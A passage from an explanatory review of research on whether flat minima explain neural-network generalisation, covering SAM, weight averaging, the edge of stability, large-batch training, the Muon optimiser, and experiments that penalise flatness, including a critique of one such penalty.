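SAM can be expected to behave differently with small groups because group size changes which kind of sharpness it penalises. For squared loss at a perfect fit, the loss on a single example curves in only one direction, so the top eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. With groups of one example and a small ρ, SAM's objective therefore penalises the trace of the full Hessian, and with the whole training set as one group it penalises the top eigenvalue. Similarly, Wen et al. (2022) proved in *How Does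 Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimizes Sharpness?* that SAM with random batches penalises a different kind of sharpness from SAM on the full training set. But random noise penalises the trace too, and it barely helped, so the trace alone is unlikely to be the explanation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that small groups change which solution training reaches. They studied a linear predictor whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, on a task where most of the true coefficients are zero. At any perfect fit, the gradient on every example is zero, so SAM's uphill step does nothing and SAM can stop there, however sharp the fit is. Any advantage must therefore come from the path that training takes. They proved that SAM with groups of one example favours better solutions than gradient descent or SAM on the full training set.

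SAM can also choose between solutions only if they differ in flatness. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization* that this variety usually comes from over-parametrisation.

### Averaging weights

According to Foret and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) showed that averaging the weights from many steps of training can also give flatter minima that generalise better.

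Averaging the weights a network visits during training can produce a flatter network. For example, the one-weight loss max(0, |w| − 1) is zero for any weight between −1 and 1. If training visits 0.9 and −0.9, each point has a flat radius of only 0.1 at zero tolerance, but their average, 0, has a flat radius of 1. Averaging can also improve a network without making it flatter. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the average of two points with equal loss on opposite sides of the minimum has a lower loss than either. A gain from averaging is therefore weak evidence that flatness helps.

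### The learning rate limits curvature

Adjusting the learning rate is a simpler way to change flatness. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, so raising the learning rate rules out the sharpest solutions.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with gradient descent on the full training set and found that the top eigenvalue usually rises until it reaches this limit, 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, for example, it rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the training loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The loss resumed its fall, unevenly, while the top eigenvalue hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

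The learning rate limits the curvature. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the top eigenvalue immediately started rising again, until training was back at the edge of stability. With steps small enough to avoid that edge, the top eigenvalue of one image network rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

With cross-entropy, the top eigenvalue usually drops at the end of training, because the loss has little curvature when predictions are confident. Small-batch SGD has no fixed limit on the top eigenvalue, but larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the top eigenvalue affects generalisation.

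### Flatter networks that do no better

If low curvature caused good generalisation, any change to training that lowered curvature should improve test performance. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this with five kinds of change. They trained each network to 99% training accuracy and measured its top Hessian eigenvalue on a subset of the training data. The dropout tests used a small network on Fashion-MNIST, and the others used VGG-11, an image network, on CIFAR-10.

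| Change to training | Top eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Higher learning rate and batch size, in proportion | falls | about the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batches | falls | rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | falls | no gain, sometimes a loss |
| Dropout probability up to 0.2 | falls | rises slightly |
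| Much higher dropout probability | falls | falls |
| Adding batch normalisation, high learning rate | about the same | rises |

The flat-minimum hypothesis fits the small-batch results. With large batches and everything else held fixed, the same change flattens the network just as reliably but no longer improves test performance. This cannot be because large-batch networks are still too sharp to benefit, since some had top eigenvalues similar to those of small-batch networks that were much more accurate.

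When batch size and learning rate were scaled by the same factor, the networks trained with larger learning rates were flatter but had nearly the same test accuracy. The ratio of learning rate to batch size sets how noisy SGD is, and the results suggest that this noise matters more for test accuracy than curvature does.

Whether SAM fails with large batches depends on the network. It also failed in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, but in a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, stronger SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes. Kaur and colleagues ran the VGG-11 experiment only once.

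Kaur and colleagues tested only the top eigenvalue, and they say that their results need not hold for other measures such as the trace. Cheng and colleagues found that curvature at the solution predicted generalisation poorly, whereas sharpness some distance away predicted it much better. The tests of Kaur and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against curvature as the cause than against flatness in general. Similarly, in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), networks trained on CIFAR-100 with regularisation tended to have larger top eigenvalues than those trained without it, but generalised better.

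Some methods nevertheless aim directly at the top eigenvalue. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, penalise an upper limit on it,

mean of the eigenvalues + √(N − 1) × their standard deviation,

where N is the number of weights. For eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, the limit is 5.05 + 4.95, or exactly 10. They derived an exact formula for the gradient of this limit and reached solutions as flat as SAM's, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If Kaur and colleagues are right, reaching such solutions is not by itself a reason to expect better test accuracy.

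### The large-batch gap

Keskar and colleagues had found that large batches give sharper solutions and worse test accuracy. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, traced the loss of accuracy to the smaller number of weight updates that networks receive when trained with large batches for the usual number of epochs. Batches of 4,096 images, for example, give about 1/32 as many updates as batches of 128.

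They first matched the noise of large-batch training to that of small-batch training. The variance of an SGD step is proportional to η²/M, where η is the learning rate and M is the batch size, so they raised the learning rate in proportion to √M. They also changed batch normalisation to compute its averages over small parts of each large batch. These two changes could cut the loss of accuracy from 5 percentage points to between 1 and 2. They then closed the remaining gap by training the large-batch networks until they had received as many updates as the small-batch ones, which takes 32 times as many epochs in the example above.

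The number of updates could therefore also explain the correlation between sharpness and test accuracy in the large-batch experiments. But more updates might still improve test accuracy by leading to flatter minima. Hoffer and colleagues found that the distance from the initial weights grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. They argue informally that a minimum of width d is at least a distance d away, so reaching it takes about exp(d) updates. On this account, longer training helps because it reaches wider minima. Hoffer and colleagues assume that wide minima generalise better, so their argument is not evidence for that claim.

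### A new optimiser and an old limit

If flatness drove test performance, it should also help explain why some optimisers do better than others. A 2026 study by Čović and colleagues tests this with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each layer's update to have roughly the same strength in every direction of the weight matrix. The study used settings tuned for each optimiser and 64 runs for each row of the table. The table reports adaptive sharpness multiplied by 100.

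| Learning rate | Optimiser | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon | 97% | 90% | 0.82 |
| Fixed | SGD | 87% | 80% | 2.06 |
| Fixed | Adam | 91% | 87% | 1.93 |
| Decaying | Muon | 100% | 94% | 0.71 |
| Decaying | SGD | 98% | 92% | 0.32 |
| Decaying | Adam | 99% | 92% | 0.56 |

Of the three optimisers, Muon gave the most accurate networks with both fixed and decaying learning rates, but its networks were the flattest with the fixed rate and the sharpest with the decaying rate. Switching SGD to a decaying learning rate cut sharpness by a factor of six and raised held-out accuracy by 12 points. Training accuracy rose by 11 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from fitting the training data better, not from a smaller generalisation gap.

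Muon also exceeds the usual limit on curvature. For optimisers that rescale each weight's step, such as Adam, this limit applies to the top eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. With momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, the limit is (2 + 2μ)/η, where μ is the momentum setting and η is the learning rate, or 3.8/η at μ = 0.9. In full-batch experiments on a small network, Adam stayed near its limit, but Muon went well above it without diverging. Čović and colleagues suspect that Muon's steps do not line up with the steepest directions, and leave Muon's exact limit as an open question.

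### Making networks sharp on purpose

The methods above all try to make networks flatter or do so as a side effect. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) instead penalised flat solutions to test whether networks could still generalise.

Han and colleagues started with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise. Because memorising and generalising happen at different times, grokking can show what changes when a network begins to generalise. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, with half of the examples for training and half for validation. They then measured the relative flatness of the network's last layer, which is the layer's curvature multiplied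 by the size of its weights. Higher values mean the network is sharper. Relative flatness stayed high during memorisation and fell steeply at about the time validation accuracy rose.

They compared flatness with neural collapse, in which the network's internal representations of each class shrink to a single point. Neural collapse began earlier, during memorisation. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty against collapse, the representations spread out but validation accuracy did not change. They concluded that networks can generalise without neural collapse.

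Then they tested flatness in the same way. They subtracted a multiple of

‖W‖² × ‖φ‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)

from the training loss, so that training pushed this quantity up. Here W is the weight matrix of the last layer, φ the features that enter it and p the vector of class probabilities. The formula is an upper limit on relative flatness and is much cheaper to compute. The last factor is largest when the network is unsure of its answer. Left alone, training would make the weights grow without limit, so Han and colleagues fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped ‖W‖ at 50.

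On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the penalty throughout reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with 78% at best. On 100 classes of ImageNet, they reached about 38%, compared with 43%. When Han and colleagues removed the penalty partway through training, validation accuracy rose and the sharpness measure fell, from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 22,213 to 313 on ImageNet. The effect also appeared when they fine-tuned two small language models to classify the sentiment of sentences. They concluded that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, although in their abstract they call it "potentially necessary".

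This is a better test than a correlation, because Han and colleagues deliberately changed the sharpness measure, and did so on several tasks. But the penalty also rewards uncertainty, which they acknowledge conflicts with cross-entropy's reward for confident correct answers. On CIFAR-10, the largest value the penalty can take is 50² × 1 × 0.9 = 2,250, when all ten classes have equal probability. The measured value of 2,210 is 98% of that, which suggests that the penalised network gave nearly equal probabilities to every class. It could still rank the correct class first, but its lower accuracy might come from this pressure towards uncertainty and not from sharpness. The recovery is also hard to attribute to flatness alone, because Han and colleagues stopped fixing the feature length and added standard regularisation when they removed the penalty.

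In one paper, encouraging flatter minima did not substantially improve generalisation, perhaps because SGD already finds fairly flat ones. Flatness could be necessary for good generalisation even if increasing it through further training doesn't help.

### Same predictions, different penalty

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a flaw in the penalty, and Taleghani and colleagues' formula has the same flaw. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes ‖W‖², and therefore the penalty, but does not change the softmax probabilities or relative flatness.

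For two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an image with features (1, 1), adding (10, 0) to both classes' weights raises the penalty from 2 to 222. Larger shifts can raise it without limit.

This affects training because the penalty's gradient has two parts. One part scales up the weights, and the other makes the predictions less certain. The second part is multiplied by ‖W‖², which is 111 times larger after the shift in the example. On that image, the shift doesn't change how the class weights' update affects the predictions, because both classes have probability ½ and the network is already as uncertain as it can be. On any image where the two probabilities differ, the push towards uncertainty is 111 times stronger for the shifted network. Two networks that make identical predictions therefore receive different updates, and their predictions diverge. Opazo proved that with three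 or more classes, adjusting the strength of the penalty cannot correct this in general. Training can also raise the penalty by growing the part of the weights that all classes share, without making the network sharper.

The fix is to subtract the average of the class weights from each class's weights before computing the penalty. In the example, the penalty is then 1 both before and after the shift, which is the smallest value any shift can produce.

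To see whether the flaw matters in practice, Opazo created 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions. In each pair, one network had centred class weights and the other had class weights shifted to make the penalty 100 times larger. The networks included transformers and smaller networks trained on modular arithmetic, as well as image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. After one training step with the original penalty, the two networks disagreed in all 45 pairs. In the five fully trained ResNets, some class probabilities differed by at least 0.99. With the centred penalty, the differences were close to rounding error.

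The hundredfold shift is far larger than anything Opazo found in ordinary networks. In five ResNets as trained, the original penalty was at first only 10% to 12% higher than the centred one, and weight decay narrowed the gap. Setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention, doubles the penalty on average. But the shared part can grow quickly during training that pushes the penalty up. In five CIFAR-10 runs where Opazo did not limit the shared part, it passed his threshold for runaway growth by the fourth epoch.

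Longer runs reproduced part of Han and colleagues' result. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the original penalty were on average 10.6 points less accurate than networks trained without it. After Opazo removed the penalty and changed the optimiser settings on schedule, the penalised networks' accuracy rose by 11.9 points. All three published runs of Han and colleagues' own code also showed this suppression and recovery.

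The evidence for grokking was less consistent. A run counted as delayed generalisation only if it fitted its training data while still scoring at least ten points lower on test data. None of Opazo's five runs met this standard, because three fitted the training data but had a smaller gap, and the other two had a large enough gap but did not fit the training data. Only one of Han and colleagues' three runs met it. In the runs that did not fit the training data, the penalty interfered with learning in general rather than delaying generalisation after memorisation.

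The results with the centred penalty were inconclusive. Depending on the version, one or two runs in five met the standard. In modular addition, none of the runs that Opazo saw start to generalise showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, and three others had not started by step 100,000. Even the centred penalty was more than 100 times larger than exact relative flatness on the modular arithmetic networks, so it could rise a lot without the network becoming much sharper.

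In another test, Opazo kept the original penalty's value about 100 times higher throughout training by changing only the shared part of the weights, without training on the penalty. Generalisation began at the same step in all five pairs. The penalty's measured value therefore cannot determine when a network generalises. It is still unclear whether exact relative flatness is necessary, because Opazo's test with a penalty on the exact quantity was also inconclusive.
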